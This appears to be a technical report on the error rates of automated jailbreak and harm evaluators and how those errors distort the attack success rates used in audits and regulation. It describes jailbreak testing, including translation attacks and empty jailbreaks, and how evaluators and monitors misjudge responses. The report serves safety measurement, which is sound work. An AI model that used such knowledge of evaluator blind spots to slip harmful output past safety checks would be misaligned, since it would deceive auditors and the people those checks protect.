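# How accurate automated AI safety evaluators must be for regulatory use: false positives, false negatives and directional bias

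## What automated safety evaluators do and which regulatory decisions use them

An automated safety evaluator is software that labels an AI model's responses as harmful or harmless. Developers of large language models run evaluators over thousands of responses at a time to estimate how often a model helps with requests it should refuse, such as writing a phishing email or giving instructions for a weapon. The label for each response is called a verdict, and the share of responses with a "harmful" verdict is the measured harmful rate. Researchers publish this rate to show that an attack or defence works. Companies check it before they release a model, and auditors and regulators now have reasons to check it too.

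Evaluators make mistakes, so the measured rate can differ from the true harmful rate, which is the share of responses labeled harmful in the reference data, usually by human annotators. The gap a regulator can accept depends on how the evaluator works, how testers calculate the rate and, most of all, the decision the rate is used for.

### From a prompt to a rate

Suppose an auditor wants to know how readily a model writes fraudulent emails. The auditor starts with 1,000 prompts that each ask for such an email in disguise, for example as film dialogue, training material for bank staff or a translation exercise. A script sends every prompt to the model and stores the response. The evaluator then reads each prompt and its response and returns 1 for harmful or 0 for harmless. If it returns 1 for 30 of the 1,000 responses, the measured harmful rate is 3%.

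To interpret that 3%, the auditor has to compare it with another figure. One such figure is the regulatory limit, the highest true harmful rate that a rule or an auditor would accept. If the limit is 2%, the model seems to fail. If the previous version of the model scored 6% on the same prompts, the developer seems to have halved the harmful rate. The auditor can reach either conclusion without anyone having read any of the responses.

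When the prompts are attempts to get past a model's safeguards, as they are here, researchers call the measured rate the attack success rate, or ASR. Erez, Hofman and colleagues (2026), in *When Scanners Lie*, write it as

ASR(E) = (1/N) · Σ E(xᵢ, M(xᵢ))

where xᵢ is the i-th of N attack prompts, M(xᵢ) is the model's response to it, and E is the evaluator, which turns the pair into a 0 or a 1. They put E in the name of the quantity, ASR(E), for a reason: the rate depends on the evaluator as well as on the model.

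One study measured how much the choice of evaluator matters by changing only the evaluator. It used Garak, an open-source program that sends collections of adversarial prompts to a model and reports a success rate for each type of attack. The study ran 25 attack categories against three models, with up to 100 prompts per category and three runs per model, which produced about 23,000 prompt-response pairs. Garak's own evaluators labelled the pairs, and so did Grok-4.1, a general language model using a rubric for attack success. The two sets of verdicts differed on more than 5% of responses in 22 of the 25 categories, and on more than half in six. Disagreement ranged from 1.3% to 97% across the categories.

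These figures don't show which evaluator was right. Some of the disagreement may also come from differing definitions, since Grok applied one general rubric to 25 quite different kinds of attack, whereas Garak's default evaluators vary by category. But the attack success rate changed this much while the model's responses stayed the same, so it depends on the evaluator as well as the model. A reported rate is therefore incomplete unless the evaluator is named.

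### Three kinds of evaluator

The oldest and cheapest method is to search the response for refusal phrases. A script holds a list of strings such as "I'm sorry" and "I cannot help with", and counts the attack as a success if none of them appears. The method always gives the same verdict on the same text, but it checks only for those strings, not for harm. It therefore counts an attack as successful when the model declines in wording that isn't on the list or answers with gibberish, and as failed when the model apologises and then writes the phishing email anyway. Testers still rely heavily on rules of this kind. Erez and colleagues count 82% of Garak's built-in evaluators as rule-based, a group that includes string matching and other fixed patterns.

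A second method is to train a classifier. Developers collect responses, have people label them harmful or harmless, and train a model, often a small language model, to reproduce those labels. Llama Guard, first released by Meta in 2023, is a well-known example. Such a classifier responds to the content of the text and not just to stock phrases, and it needs little enough computing power to run on very large batches. However, its accuracy depends on its training examples. If they included little about financial fraud, for example, or came from models that wrote in a different style, its labels on new material may be unreliable.

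The third method is to ask a general language model. The tester writes a rubric that explains what counts as harmful, pastes in the prompt and the response, and asks the model for a label. Some rubrics ask for a score instead, and the tester then picks the score at which a response counts as harmful. That choice also affects the measured rate. The main advantage is flexibility, because the tester can change the definition of harm by rewriting the rubric. A general model can also recognise a refusal in unfamiliar wording. Erez and colleagues show a plain refusal that a keyword matcher marks as a successful attack and a language model labels correctly. The drawbacks are cost and dependence on the rubric and the model used.

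People label at most a sample of the responses, and software labels the rest, because reading them all would take too long. At one minute per response, a single annotator would need about 380 hours, or more than nine working weeks, to label the 23,000 pairs in the Garak experiment. A careful study should have at least two annotators per response to see whether they agree, and the work has to be repeated when the developer releases a new version of the model.

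### Counting responses or counting behaviours

Two testers can use the same evaluator on the same responses and report very different attack success rates, depending on how they count. One may report the share of all responses that received a "harmful" verdict, as in the formula above. The other may report the share of behaviours for which at least one response received a "harmful" verdict. A behaviour is one specific thing that the model should refuse to do, such as writing an email that impersonates a bank, and a tester may try many prompts for each one.

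Attack success rates can be very different when counted per response and per behaviour, where a behaviour counts as broken if any attempt at it gets a "harmful" verdict. Suppose a test makes ten attempts at each of 100 behaviours, and each attempt independently has a 5% chance of a "harmful" verdict. The expected attack success rate is 5% per response but 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%, per behaviour. With a hundred attempts at each behaviour, the per-behaviour rate would be over 99% for the same model and evaluator. Real attempts are not independent, since some behaviours are much easier to elicit than others, and this usually lowers the per-behaviour rate. If 50 of the 1,000 responses get a "harmful" verdict, they could come from as few as five behaviours or as many as fifty, so a per-response rate of 5% is compatible with a per-behaviour rate anywhere from 5% to 50%.

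Counting per behaviour fits a determined attacker, who can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. Counting per response measures how often a given set of attempts works. A limit of "5% attack success" has no clear meaning unless it specifies which count it uses and, if it counts behaviours, how many attempts the tester gets. False positives also distort the per-behaviour count much more, because one mistaken "harmful" verdict is enough to mark a behaviour as broken.

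### Where a measured rate can enter an official decision

The European Commission has the most direct powers. Article 92 of the EU's AI Act allows the Commission's AI Office to evaluate general-purpose models, which can do a wide range of tasks. The article applies from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Article 92* page. The European Commission's *Article 92* page, with the text as consolidated in July 2026, gives two grounds for an evaluation. The office may check whether a provider complies with the Act when the information it has already gathered is insufficient. It may also investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after an alert from the Act's scientific panel. The Commission may appoint independent experts to do the testing.

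The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) sets out the practical arrangements for evaluating models. It entered into force on 10 August, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act* (2026) page. When the Commission requests access to a model, it can set minimum requirements for latency and throughput, which matter mainly when software is sending thousands of prompts. It can also require the provider to disable logging that could track the testers' access. A bad result may lead to fines or, in urgent cases, to interim measures that the Commission can order before it opens formal proceedings. These measures can go as far as keeping a model off the market on a prima facie finding of infringement.

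Illinois could use evaluator results less directly, through audits. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) became law in July 2026 and requires annual third-party audits, which Capitol News Illinois (2026) described as the first such mandate in the United States. The requirement applies from 1 January 2028 to large frontier developers, meaning companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The auditor examines whether the company complies with the Act, above all with the safety framework that the company must write, publish and follow. An auditor could in principle do that without testing a model. But the framework must describe how the company applies mitigations against catastrophic risks, such as help with a biological weapon, and how it uses third parties to assess whether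 those mitigations work. A measured harmful rate is natural evidence of whether they do. The audit report must state its methodology, and the company must publish a redacted copy.

California enacted two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, on 9 September 2026. SB 813 creates a designation for auditors with demonstrated expertise, called "independent verification organizations", according to the chaptered text on GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) page. The state's Government Operations Agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the application requirements, and applicants will have to list the benchmarks, metrics and methodologies they propose to use. Developers don't have to hire one of these organisations, but the law makes an audit relevant, though not conclusive, in a lawsuit over harm from an AI system. According to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, an earlier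 version of the bill would have created a state commission to publish standards for assessing models, but the enacted law does not include one.

From 1 January 2029, anyone must join a state registry before auditing the controls or systems that an AI developer needs to comply with California law, according to the final text of AB 1405 in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). Registered auditors must describe the basis for any claims they make about the accuracy of their protocols.

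None of the evaluation and audit provisions in these laws mentions automated evaluators, but all of them leave room for their use because the Commission, its experts or the auditor can choose the method. Official guidance is more explicit. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members include the EU, the UK and the US, covers tests in which software, often a language model, grades the responses. However, it excludes the tests that produce attack success rates, which are red-team tests and automated tests of whether a model refuses.

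### Certifying, comparing and flagging

An official might use an evaluator's verdicts to certify that a model stays within a limit, to compare two models or defences, or to pick out individual responses for a person to read. An evaluator can be good enough for one of these uses but useless for another.

Certification is the hardest use because the measured rate has to be close to the true rate in absolute terms. The model from the beginning had a measured rate of 3% against a limit of 2%. If the evaluator catches every harmful response but wrongly flags a little over one in a hundred harmless ones, the true rate is about 1.9% and the model should have passed. The lower the limit, the smaller the error needed to reverse the result. The European, Illinois and Californian provisions set no numerical limit on harmful responses, so for now a limit would have to come from a company's own framework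 or an auditor's criteria.

An evaluator can be less accurate when it is used to compare two versions of a model than when it is used to measure each version's true rate. If the same evaluator scores both versions, errs equally often on both, does better than chance, and has a large enough sample, the version with the higher true rate will also have the higher measured rate, even if both measured rates are wrong. But a new defence can easily make the errors unequal. If a developer retrains a model to refuse in longer and friendlier language, a phrase matcher may report more successful attacks even though the model refuses more often than before.

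Flagging does not require a rate. If the evaluator marks 400 of 10,000 responses as harmful and human reviewers read those 400, they can discard the mistaken flags, which takes only reading time. But they cannot recover a harmful response among the 9,600 that nobody reads, so the evaluator must miss very few, even if it raises many false alarms. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science leans towards this use when it recommends automated evaluation as a baseline or screening tool alongside periodic human review. Flagging may also suit enforcement. Before the Commission fines a provider, the provider can see the documents behind the preliminary findings and has at least 21 days to answer them, and a harmful response that a person has read and confirmed is much harder to explain away than a percentage.

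## False positives, false negatives and the labels they are counted against

An evaluator can label a harmless response harmful (a false positive) or a harmful response harmless (a false negative). False negatives matter most when people read only the flagged responses, and false positives matter most when an auditor certifies a model against a low limit on harmful responses. A single overall score doesn't distinguish between the two errors, so each needs its own rate.

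### Four cells and five measures

To estimate those rates, testers need a calibration set, in which each response has both a verdict and a reference label to check it against. Each response falls into one of four cells.

| | Reference label: harmful | Reference label: harmless |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict: harmful | true positive (TP) | false positive (FP) |
| Verdict: harmless | false negative (FN) | true negative (TN) |

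The usual measures all come from these four counts, but they divide by different totals.

- False positive rate: FPR = FP / (FP + TN). The denominator is every harmless response.
- False negative rate: FNR = FN / (FN + TP). The denominator is every harmful response. Many papers print recall instead, which is 1 − FNR.
- Precision = TP / (TP + FP). The denominator is every "harmful" verdict, right or wrong.
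- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + FP + FN + TN). The denominator is every response.
- Cohen's kappa = (accuracy − chance) / (1 − chance), where "chance" is the agreement to expect if the evaluator gave out the same number of "harmful" verdicts at random. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

The false positive rate is easy to confuse with the share of "harmful" verdicts that are wrong, because both have the number of false positives as the numerator, and some published error rates use the wrong denominator.

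Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, tested four evaluators on 596 responses from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests that comes with its own trained classifier. Three people had labelled each response, and Gao used the majority label as the reference. One evaluator was the HarmBench classifier. The other three were small general language models given a short rubric for judging whether the response complied with the harmful request.

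The paper reports precision, recall and accuracy but not the full confusion matrix. It gives 47 true positives and a recall of 0.174 for the model Qwen2.5-7B, so the set must contain about 47 / 0.174 = 270 harmful responses, which leaves 326 harmless ones. The figures for the other evaluators fit the same split. The counts, false positive rates and kappas below are likewise calculated from the paper's figures.

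| Evaluator | TP | FP | FN | TN | FPR | FNR | Precision | Accuracy | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 263 | 52 | 7 | 274 | 16.0% | 2.6% | 83% | 90% | 0.80 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 175 | 41 | 95 | 285 | 12.6% | 35.2% | 81% | 77% | 0.53 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47 | 3 | 223 | 323 | 0.9% | 82.6% | 94% | 62% | 0.18 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 16 | 2 | 254 | 324 | 0.6% | 94.1% | 89% | 57% | 0.06 |

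The HarmBench classifier labelled 315 responses harmful and was right about 263 of them, a precision of 83%. The other 52 were false positives, 16% of the 326 harmless responses. The classifier labelled 53% of all responses harmful and the annotators 45%, so their expected agreement by chance is 0.53 × 0.45 + 0.47 × 0.55, or about 0.50. Their observed agreement was 0.90, so kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

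Qwen2.5-7B has the highest precision of the four but misses 83% of the harmful responses, because it labels few responses harmful and is usually right when it does. An auditor who saw only the precision column would pick it. The true harmful rate in this set is 45%, but the HarmBench classifier would give a rate of 53% and Qwen2.5-3B a rate of 3%.

These results come from one author and one dataset, and they are weak evidence about the evaluators that a well-funded auditor would use. Gao chose open models that run on one free graphics card and didn't tune their prompts, so some of the missed harm may be due to the wording of the rubric. The false positive rates of the two Qwen models are based on three and two mistakes, respectively. The dataset may also overstate the HarmBench classifier's accuracy, because HarmBench's developers built the dataset to validate that classifier.

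### How stronger models do

Larger language models do better, although few papers report both error rates. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (2026) reports both. Three experts labelled 100 responses, and against their majority label, a 2023 version of GPT-4 had a false positive rate of 4.8% and a false negative rate of 13.2%. A keyword matcher had the same false negative rate but a false positive rate of 53.2%. The percentages imply that only 38 responses were harmful, so GPT-4 missed five, and a 95% confidence interval for its false negative rate runs from roughly 6% to 27%.

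Newer models have had much larger tests, but the results are reported in less detail. *Regime-Conditional Verification* (2026) compared the verdicts of GPT-5-nano, a small OpenAI model, with the human labels in two public datasets. The verdicts matched 91.9% of 16,422 labels in one and 93.0% of 11,708 in the other. The paper doesn't split the mismatches into false positives and false negatives.

Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 evaluators, including GPT-5.2 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet, on deliberately difficult material. They report balanced accuracy, the average of an evaluator's accuracy on harmful responses and its accuracy on harmless ones. Mean balanced accuracy was 73% on responses in four languages, 66% on English responses about recent slang and events, and 78% on a sample from SORRY-Bench, a public test of refusals. Some of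 the evaluators were quite small models, so the best ones probably scored above these means.

Balanced accuracy determines the sum of the false positive rate (FPR) and the false negative rate (FNR), but not the size of each. At a balanced accuracy of 73%, they add up to 54 percentage points, which could mean 27% each or 4% and 50%. The same information often appears as discrimination, J = 1 − FPR − FNR, which is 1 for a perfect evaluator and 0 for one whose verdicts carry no information. A balanced accuracy of 73% corresponds to a J of 0.46, compared with 0.81 for the HarmBench classifier in Gao's test and 0.82 for GPT-4 on the 100 expert-labelled responses.

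Strong models don't all err in the same direction either. On a test of human-rights violations, *UDHRBench* (2026) found that Grok and Gemini produced more false negatives than false positives, while ChatGPT did the reverse. Because these are counts, the balance between them depends partly on how many violations the test contains.

Sometimes an evaluator returns no verdict on a response, which then cannot be counted in any of the four cells of the confusion matrix. Claude 4.5 Sonnet returned no usable label for more than 10% of the SORRY-Bench sample because of safety filtering, and Alloula and colleagues left the model out of that comparison. If a filter blocks mostly the worst content, dropping the blocked responses removes the cases the auditor most needs to know about.

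### How the mix of responses changes the scores

Most responses in a realistic test are harmless, so accuracy is a poor guide to how well an evaluator detects harm. If 5% of responses are harmful, an evaluator that labels every response harmless is 95% accurate but detects none of the harmful ones. Applying the error rates of Gao's evaluators to this mix lowers the HarmBench classifier's accuracy from 90% to 85% and raises Qwen2.5-3B's from 57% to 95%, even though Qwen2.5-3B still misses 94% of harmful responses.

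This happens in published comparisons too. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges the Judges?*, ran seven safety classifiers on about 35,000 Chinese-language responses to disguised harmful requests. About 80% of the responses were harmless by the reference labels, so always answering "harmless" would score 80%. WildGuard scored 82% and missed 77% of the harmful responses. YuFeng-XGuard scored 83% and missed 36%, at the price of a false positive rate of 12% instead of 3%. One point of accuracy separates two evaluators that an auditor would use for quite different jobs. (Language models produced most of the reference labels in this study, and experts audited samples of them.)

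Kappa is meant to correct for chance agreement. GPT-5-nano matched 93.0% of the labels in the second dataset and 91.9% in the first, but its kappa was lower in the second, at 0.77 compared with 0.84. These figures imply that chance alone would produce about 70% agreement in the second dataset and 50% in the first, because one label dominates the second.

*LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case. It tested whether evaluators gave the same verdict on a response after it was translated into other languages. On responses to requests for things like financial advice, the model Command-A gave matching safety verdicts 98.67% of the time, but Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa, was only 0.09. Nearly all the verdicts were the same label, so they would have matched about as often by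 chance.

But kappa changes with the share of responses that are harmful, even when the evaluator's error rates stay the same. With the error rates in Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier has a kappa of 0.80 when 45% of responses are harmful and 0.17 when 2% are. A low kappa on a test with few harmful responses may therefore result as much from the test's mix of responses as from the evaluator's errors.

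Precision is where this matters most in practice. Write p for the true harmful rate. Then

precision = p(1 − FNR) / [p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR]

The HarmBench classifier's precision is 83% when 45% of responses are harmful, as in Gao's data. If only 2% of 10,000 responses were harmful, it would flag 195 of the 200 harmful responses and 1,563, or about 16%, of the 9,800 harmless ones. Only 195 of its 1,758 flags would be correct, a precision of 11%. Qwen2.5-7B's precision would fall from 94% to about 28%, though the 28% is uncertain because it depends on only three false positives.

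A precision figure applies only at the true harmful rate at which it was measured. A tester who corrects a measured rate by multiplying it by precision therefore needs a precision figure from the same mix of responses. FPR and FNR don't depend on the ratio of harmful to harmless responses, because each is calculated within one reference label. They can still change when the responses change, such as when a new attack produces stranger text, but they are the better figures to carry from a calibration set to a real test.

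### Does harmful mean compliant or useful?

All these measures treat the reference label as correct. Suppose someone asks a model how to build a bomb, and the model agrees to help but writes nonsense. Its safeguards failed because it complied, but it gave the person nothing they could use. Whether an annotator should label this response harmful depends on what the test is for.

*A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks* (Souly, Lu and colleagues, 2024) made this problem well known. A jailbreak is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, and an empty one does so without producing anything useful to an attacker. An earlier paper had claimed that just translating harmful requests into Scots Gaelic worked against GPT-4 43% of the time. When Souly and colleagues tried to reproduce this result, the outputs were mostly vacuous or incoherent.

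Their own evaluator, StrongREJECT, scores usefulness. A language model decides whether the response refuses (1) or not (0), and rates how specific and how convincing it is, each on a scale that runs from 0 to 1 after conversion. The final score is

(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

A refusal scores 0, and so does a willing answer with no content.

To compare evaluators, Souly and colleagues had five people rate how far the jailbreak had succeeded in each of 1,361 responses, then converted the ratings to a scale from 0 to 1 and took the median. Searching for refusal phrases overstated jailbreak success by 0.48 on average. Asking a language model only whether the response was a refusal overstated it by 0.35, while OpenAI's moderation tool, which looks for toxic content, understated it by 0.16. The average scores from StrongREJECT and the HarmBench classifier were both within about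 0.02 of the human average.

Empty jailbreaks are common because many jailbreaks make the model worse at answering. Souly and colleagues tried 37 jailbreaks on Dolphin, a model trained to remove its safety refusals, so any change in score had to come from the model's ability rather than its willingness to answer. They also applied the jailbreaks to harmless exam questions for GPT-4o. In both tests, the jailbreaks that best overcame refusals tended to lower answer quality the most. Newer models may lose less quality, but an evaluator that checks only for refusal will still make its largest errors on the jailbreaks that look strongest.

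An evaluator's error rates can change greatly with the definition of "harmful". Suppose a set of 100 responses contains 60 refusals, 25 answers that comply but are empty, and 15 useful answers. An evaluator that flags all 40 non-refusals makes no errors if "harmful" means compliant. If "harmful" means useful, 25 of the 85 harmless responses are wrongly flagged, a false positive rate of 29%. An evaluator that flags only the 15 useful answers makes no errors under the usefulness definition, but under the compliance definition it misses 25 of the 40 harmful responses, a false negative rate of 63%.

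In *A Coin Flip for Safety*, Schwinn, Ladenburger and colleagues (2026) told annotators to label intent and compliance, so malicious code that wouldn't run could still count as harmful, and so could a partial answer with heavy caveats.

There is a good case for labelling compliance rather than usefulness. An annotator can see that a model complied without knowing whether the chemistry is right. Even an empty answer shows that the safeguard failed, and a more capable model with the same weakness might fill in the content. Usefulness is closer to the danger most people have in mind, but it is much harder to label. Souly and colleagues restricted their test to questions that a person with internet access could answer well in under an hour. This helps annotators check the answers but leaves out most of what worries people about biological weapons.

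Usefulness seems the better definition for an audit of catastrophic risk, such as the one Illinois requires, provided the auditor can find annotators with the right expertise. Compliance is enough for checking a company's promise that its model will refuse certain requests. An error rate measured under one definition shouldn't be used to support a claim made under the other.

Many borderline cases involve no jailbreak. In one of Yang and colleagues' examples, a user asks for a translation of a French sentence that calls smoking one of life's pleasures and says talk of its dangers only creates panic. The model translates it accurately and adds no warning. The reference label is unsafe, because the answer repeats a harmful message. YuFeng-XGuard labelled it safe, which counts as a false negative, though many people would agree with that label. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found a similar disagreement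 over advice in regulated fields such as finance. Claude Haiku 4.5 labelled most of the responses unsafe on the grounds that a language model shouldn't give such advice, and the other evaluators mostly did not.

Writing the official definition into an evaluator's rubric may do little to bring its verdicts into line with that definition. In their main experiment, which used user requests instead of responses, Alloula and colleagues altered the definition of "unsafe". One version made any mention of self-harm safe and any mention of sexual content unsafe. On requests in four languages, the altered definitions should have changed more than 15% of the verdicts, but the evaluators changed about 5% on average. Removing the definition made almost no difference to accuracy.

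The evaluators could follow the new rules to some extent. When the researchers presented the same rules as a sorting task with categories "1" and "2", without mentioning safety, the evaluators changed more than twice as many verdicts. The word "safe" probably led them to apply a notion of safety learned in training. A regulator who writes a legal definition into a rubric would therefore need reference labels made under that definition to check whether the evaluator applies it.

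### When annotators disagree

People who share a definition still disagree about individual responses, which limits how high any accuracy figure can be. *Few-Shot Truly Benign DPO Attack for Jailbreaking LLMs* (2026) compared GPT-5-mini with two annotators on 288 responses. The model agreed with one annotator 82% of the time and with the other 81%, while the annotators agreed with each other only 76%. The paper takes this as evidence that GPT-5-mini is reliable.

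The two annotators gave opposite labels to 69 of the 288 responses, and any verdict on those must match one annotator and contradict the other. An evaluator that matched the annotators every time they agreed would therefore average only 88% agreement with them. GPT-5-mini's 82% means it matched them on 201 of the 219 responses where they agreed, or 92%, and contradicted both on the other 18. That is a decent result, but almost a quarter of the set still has no settled answer, even though GPT-5-mini agreed with the annotators more often than they agreed with each other.

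This sample was half harmful by design, and a set full of plain refusals would have fewer disputes. Even so, under a 2% limit the disputed responses could easily outnumber the harmful ones that the limit allows, and whether the model passed would then depend on how the annotators settled the disputes. Small gaps between evaluators mean little for the same reason. In *DoubtProbe* (2026), four language models matched the majority label of three experts on 88% to 90% of 400 responses to benign requests, but the experts' own agreement was only 90%, so these results are not a sound basis for ranking the four models.

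Some disagreement between annotators is error. Gao had two people label 80 responses that wrapped harmful text in harmless text, such as an opening refusal. They disagreed on five, and in two of those the refusal had misled one annotator, much as it would mislead an evaluator that searches for set phrases.

Disagreement over individual responses doesn't always change the overall rate. *Beyond the Safety Bundle* (2024) reports a second round of labelling for 400 items from a public dataset. The number labelled harmful rose only from 162 to 170, yet kappa between the two rounds was only 0.50, because many labels had changed but the changes nearly cancelled out. Labels like these might be good enough for estimating a rate, but they are a weak basis for saying that a particular response broke a rule.

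Testers often ask annotators to recheck their labels, but this can make the labels seem more reliable than they are. *Interface-Induced Trajectory Censoring* (2026) reports that an annotator rechecked 13 of 98 model outputs and reversed 10 labels, which raised kappa with an automated classifier from 0.71 to 0.94. The annotator and the classifier had disagreed on all 13 and agreed on the rest, so the recheck could not lower agreement, and the paper warns that the increase is not evidence of reliability. A fair recheck would also include a random sample of the outputs on which they had agreed.

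The alternative is to label some responses as doubtful. Yang and colleagues labelled only 465 of their 37,660 responses "disputed" and left them out of the error rates, but 365 of those came from two types of attack that use encoded text. The error rates for those two attacks therefore describe only the clearer cases. Qwen3Guard, one of the seven classifiers, can also return "disputed" as its verdict. Counting those verdicts as harmless gives the classifier an FPR of 7% and an FNR of 55%, while counting them as harmful gives 15% and 40%. An auditor should decide how to count these verdicts before seeing the results, because afterwards it is too easy to choose the rule that gives the preferred answer.

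## How false positives hide the effect of a defence

A good defence can look weak because it turns harmful responses into harmless ones, and the evaluator wrongly flags some harmless responses as harmful. As the true harmful rate falls, false positives make up a growing share of the measured rate, even if the evaluator is equally accurate on the defended and undefended models.

### The measured-rate formula

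Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses and 200 of them are harmful. In Gao's test, the HarmBench classifier had a false positive rate of 16% and a false negative rate of 2.6%. At those rates, it would flag about 195 of the 200 harmful responses and about 128 of the 800 harmless ones. The measured harmful rate would be about 32%, although the true rate is 20%.

For any true harmful rate p,

measured rate = (1 − FNR) × p + FPR × (1 − p)

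The first term counts the correct flags and the second counts the mistaken ones. Collecting the terms that contain p gives a shorter form, where J is the evaluator's discrimination, 1 − FPR − FNR:

measured rate = FPR + J × p

If J is positive, the measured rate is lowest when p = 0, where it equals the false positive rate. With the HarmBench classifier, a model that never produced a harmful response would still have a measured rate of about 16%. A small sample might give a slightly lower figure by chance, while counting per behaviour over many attempts would raise it.

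If an undefended model has a true rate of p₀ and a defended one has p₁, subtracting one measured rate from the other cancels the formula's false positive rate and leaves J × (p₀ − p₁), so the measured difference is only J times the real one. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) derives this result and recommends choosing evaluators by J, or equivalently by balanced accuracy, when the aim is to compare models.

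Developers often report a defence's effect as a relative reduction, such as "90% fewer harmful responses". To get the apparent relative reduction, divide J × (p₀ − p₁) by the undefended model's measured rate, m₀. Since J × p₀ = m₀ − FPR, the result simplifies to

apparent reduction = true reduction × (1 − FPR / m₀)

The false negative rate affects the apparent reduction only through m₀. If the false positive rate is zero and the evaluator misses the same share of harmful responses for both models, the apparent reduction equals the true one, however large that share is.

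### A 90% reduction that looks like 45%

If a defence cut the true harmful rate from 20% to 2%, the HarmBench classifier would show a fall from 32% to 18%. The measured drop of about 15 percentage points is fairly close to the real 18, but the 90% reduction would look like 45%. The classifier would report a rate of 16% even if no responses were harmful, so a perfect defence would seem to remove only about half the harm, and no model could meet a 10% limit with this evaluator.

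Qwen2.5-7B, one of the general models in Gao's test, had an FPR of 0.9% and an FNR of 83%. An auditor using it would measure the same defence as cutting the harmful rate from 4.2% to 1.2%. This 70% reduction is closer to the true 90% than the HarmBench classifier's 45%, because Qwen2.5-7B produces so few false positives. But the measured rates are far below the true rates of 20% and 2%. Under a 5% limit, the auditor would pass the undefended model, whereas one using the HarmBench classifier would fail even the defended model.

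Newer evaluators have a lower floor. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, tested six on two sets of human-labelled responses. The best was JADES, which splits a harmful request into sub-questions and scores how well the response answers each. Its false positive rate was 5.8% on one set and 3.9% on the other. The scores on the second set imply 10 false positives among 257 harmless responses and 6 misses among 73 harmful ones, an FNR of 8.2%. (The same calculation gives an FPR of about 12% for the JailbreakBench evaluator.)

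| Evaluator | FPR | FNR | Measured rate, undefended (true rate 20%) | Measured rate, defended (true rate 2%) | Apparent reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect evaluator | 0% | 0% | 20% | 2% | 90% |
| JADES | 3.9% | 8.2% | 21.5% | 5.6% | 74% |
| HarmBench classifier | 16.0% | 2.6% | 32.2% | 17.6% | 45% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.9% | 82.6% | 4.2% | 1.2% | 70% |

With JADES, the defended model would still fail a 5% limit, and no model could reliably meet a limit of 3%.

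Vaccine researchers have studied this problem in peer-reviewed work. Rosenbloom, Dudášová and colleagues (2023), in *Replicate Testing of Clinical Endpoints Can Prevent No-Go Decisions for Beneficial Vaccines*, describe a trial with 2,000 vaccinated people, 2,000 people on a placebo and an infection rate of 2% without the vaccine. The vaccine prevents every infection, but the test for infection has a 1% false positive rate. The trial would record about 60 cases in the placebo group, 40 of them real, and 20 in the vaccinated group, all false positives. A vaccine that is 100% effective would look about 67% effective. Their formula for this loss, the same as the one above, is FPR divided by the measured rate in the placebo group. They warn that the loss can lead companies to abandon good vaccines.

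False negatives that are equally common in both groups distort a relative effect much less than false positives do. In the simulated studies in *Addressing misclassification bias in vaccine effectiveness studies with an application to Covid-19*, false negatives alone biased the estimated odds ratio by at most 3%. Adding a 1% false positive rate biased it by 8% to 38% and made the vaccine look weaker in every scenario.

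### How many more responses a test needs

Shrinking the difference also makes it harder to distinguish from chance. For a test with an 80% chance of detecting a difference at the usual 5% significance level, the number of responses needed from each model is roughly

n = 7.85 × [m₀(1 − m₀) + m₁(1 − m₁)] / (m₀ − m₁)²

where m₀ and m₁ are the measured rates. J shrinks the difference in the denominator, and the difference is squared, so halving J alone would roughly quadruple n. False positives also usually increase the numerator, because they add random variation to both rates. The table applies the formula to the same four evaluators.

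| Evaluator | Responses per model, true rate 20% → 2% | Responses per model, true rate 4% → 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect evaluator | 44 | 1,100 |
| JADES | 70 | 3,100 |
| HarmBench classifier | 133 | 8,900 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 470 | 20,000 |

Any of these evaluators can easily detect a large effect. Detection is harder when both models are already fairly safe, which is likely when a company compares two versions of a released model. If the harmful rate falls from 4% to 2%, a perfect evaluator would detect the improvement about 96% of the time with 2,000 responses per model. The chance drops to about 61% with JADES, 26% with the HarmBench classifier and 14% with Qwen2.5-7B.

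An evaluator with a higher J doesn't always need fewer responses to compare two models. For such comparisons, Collot and colleagues prefer an evaluator with a J of 0.61 and a false positive rate of 15% to one with a J of 0.49 and a false positive rate of 8%. By the formula above, though, both would need about 3,800 to 3,900 responses per model to tell a true rate of 8% from one of 4%, because the first evaluator's extra false positives cancel its advantage in J. In Collot and colleagues' simulations, choosing by J worked better on average than choosing by accuracy, but the simulations covered a wide range of true rates, from 1% to 50%.

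Testing more responses reduces the random error but doesn't lower the floor that false positives put under the measured harmful rate. With a million responses, the HarmBench classifier would still give the defended model a harmful rate of about 18%. A tester who knows the classifier's error rates can correct the measured rate, but this doesn't recover the lost statistical power. *Power and sample size considerations for test-negative design with bias correction*, which ran simulations of malaria vaccine studies, found that correcting for a test with 98% specificity (an FPR of 2%) removed the bias but left power about as low as before.

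### When a defence changes the error rates

All of this assumes that the evaluator errs equally often on both models. If it doesn't, the false positive rates no longer cancel, and the measured difference becomes

m₀ − m₁ = (FPR₀ − FPR₁) + (J₀p₀ − J₁p₁)

When harm is rare, the first bracket can easily outweigh the second. In the HarmBench example, the defence would appear to have no effect if the classifier's false positive rate rose from 16% on the undefended model to 31% on the defended one.

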